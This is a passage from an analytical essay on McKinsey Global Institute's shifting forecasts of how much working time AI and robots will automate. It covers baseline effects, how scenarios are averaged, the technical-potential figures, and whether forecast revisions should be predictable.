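These are the most comparable figures MGI has published, and they fell slightly or stayed the same during more than two years of very fast progress in AI. The American figure could have fallen without MGI becoming any more cautious, because the forecasts use different starting points. The first is a share of the work people did in 2022, and the latest is a share of the work they did in 2024. If employers had automated 3 percent of the 2022 hours in between, those hours would no longer be part of current work, and the old forecast of 29.5 percent would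 become 27.3 percent of what remained.

MGI seems to doubt its midpoint scenario for Europe. Hazan and colleagues added a slower scenario, halfway between the midpoint and the late case, because the midpoint would require European workers to change occupations about twice as fast as they did before the pandemic. In Johansson and colleagues' version of this scenario, employers automate 15 percent of hours by 2030.

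The 2024 report puts the midpoint for 2035 at 48 percent of working hours in the United States and 45 percent in Europe, so half of American working time would be automated by about 2036. MGI had not brought its forecast forward, even though this is nine years before its 2045 date. The 2045 date covers many countries with lower wages, where automation pays off later. It also appears to be halfway between the years when the early and late scenarios reach half, whereas the American figure averages the shares automated in the two scenarios in a given year. That average can be close to half in 2035 because the early scenario is far past halfway, while the late one, at 3.7 percent in 2030, is probably still decades from it. The two methods would agree if both adoption curves had the same symmetrical shape, but the late curve is flatter, which brings the average share to half sooner.

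The estimates of technical potential are also easy to misread. McKinsey's headline figure was 60 to 70 percent of working time in 2023 and 57 percent of American working hours in November 2025. Yee and colleagues explain in a note that 57 percent is the late scenario, that the early one gives 65 percent, and that 60 to 70 percent was the early scenario for the world. MGI had changed which scenario it put first, so the lower headline does not mean that it thought machines had become less capable. The eight-point gap between the American scenarios reflects disagreement about what machines can already do.

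Of the 57 percent, software agents account for 44 points and robots for 13. The 2025 report still describes fine motor skill and dexterity as obstacles to automating most physical work. It puts the price of an advanced humanoid robot at $150,000 to $500,000 and says large-scale adoption would require a price of roughly $20,000 to $50,000. This is consistent with MGI's decision in 2023 not to change its dates for physical capabilities.

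### Are MGI's revisions predictable?

A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably ignoring something. If MGI's experts expected their next review to move a date from 2045 to 2040, they would already have a reason to say 2040. For a forecaster who uses all the available information, the average of the possible next forecasts should equal the present one:

E[F₂ | I₁] = F₁

F₁ is the expected date now, F₂ is the expected date after the next review, and I₁ is everything known now. The next forecast may be very different from the present one, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average.

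The 2023 revision alone is not enough to show that MGI habitually predicts automation too late, because well-calibrated forecasters also get surprised. The eight capability dates that moved earlier add little evidence, since they largely reflect the same surprise. A second revision in the same direction would not add much either, because if each revision were equally likely to go either way, two in a row would match half the time. The chance of such a run would fall below 5 percent only after six matching revisions, and at one revision every six years, MGI would publish the sixth in the mid-2050s.

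Counting how many revisions go each way can mislead, because the rule is about their average size. Suppose each year has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough that brings a forecaster's expected date nine years earlier, and the forecaster moves the date one year later whenever no breakthrough occurs. The average revision is zero, as it should be, although nine out of ten go the same way. This forecaster would sometimes move the date much earlier after years of small delays.

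The later American figures do not show a steady drift toward faster automation. The midpoint of MGI's forecast for 2030 fell from 29.5 to 27 percent, so anyone who concluded in 2023 that MGI was always too slow, and expected it to raise that forecast next, would have been wrong. But the change of baseline may explain the fall, and the rule that forecast revisions should not be predictable applies only loosely to MGI's midpoint, which is not an expected value. For a proper test, MGI would have to forecast the same quantity repeatedly, for the same countries and the same mix of work, and attach probabilities to its ranges.
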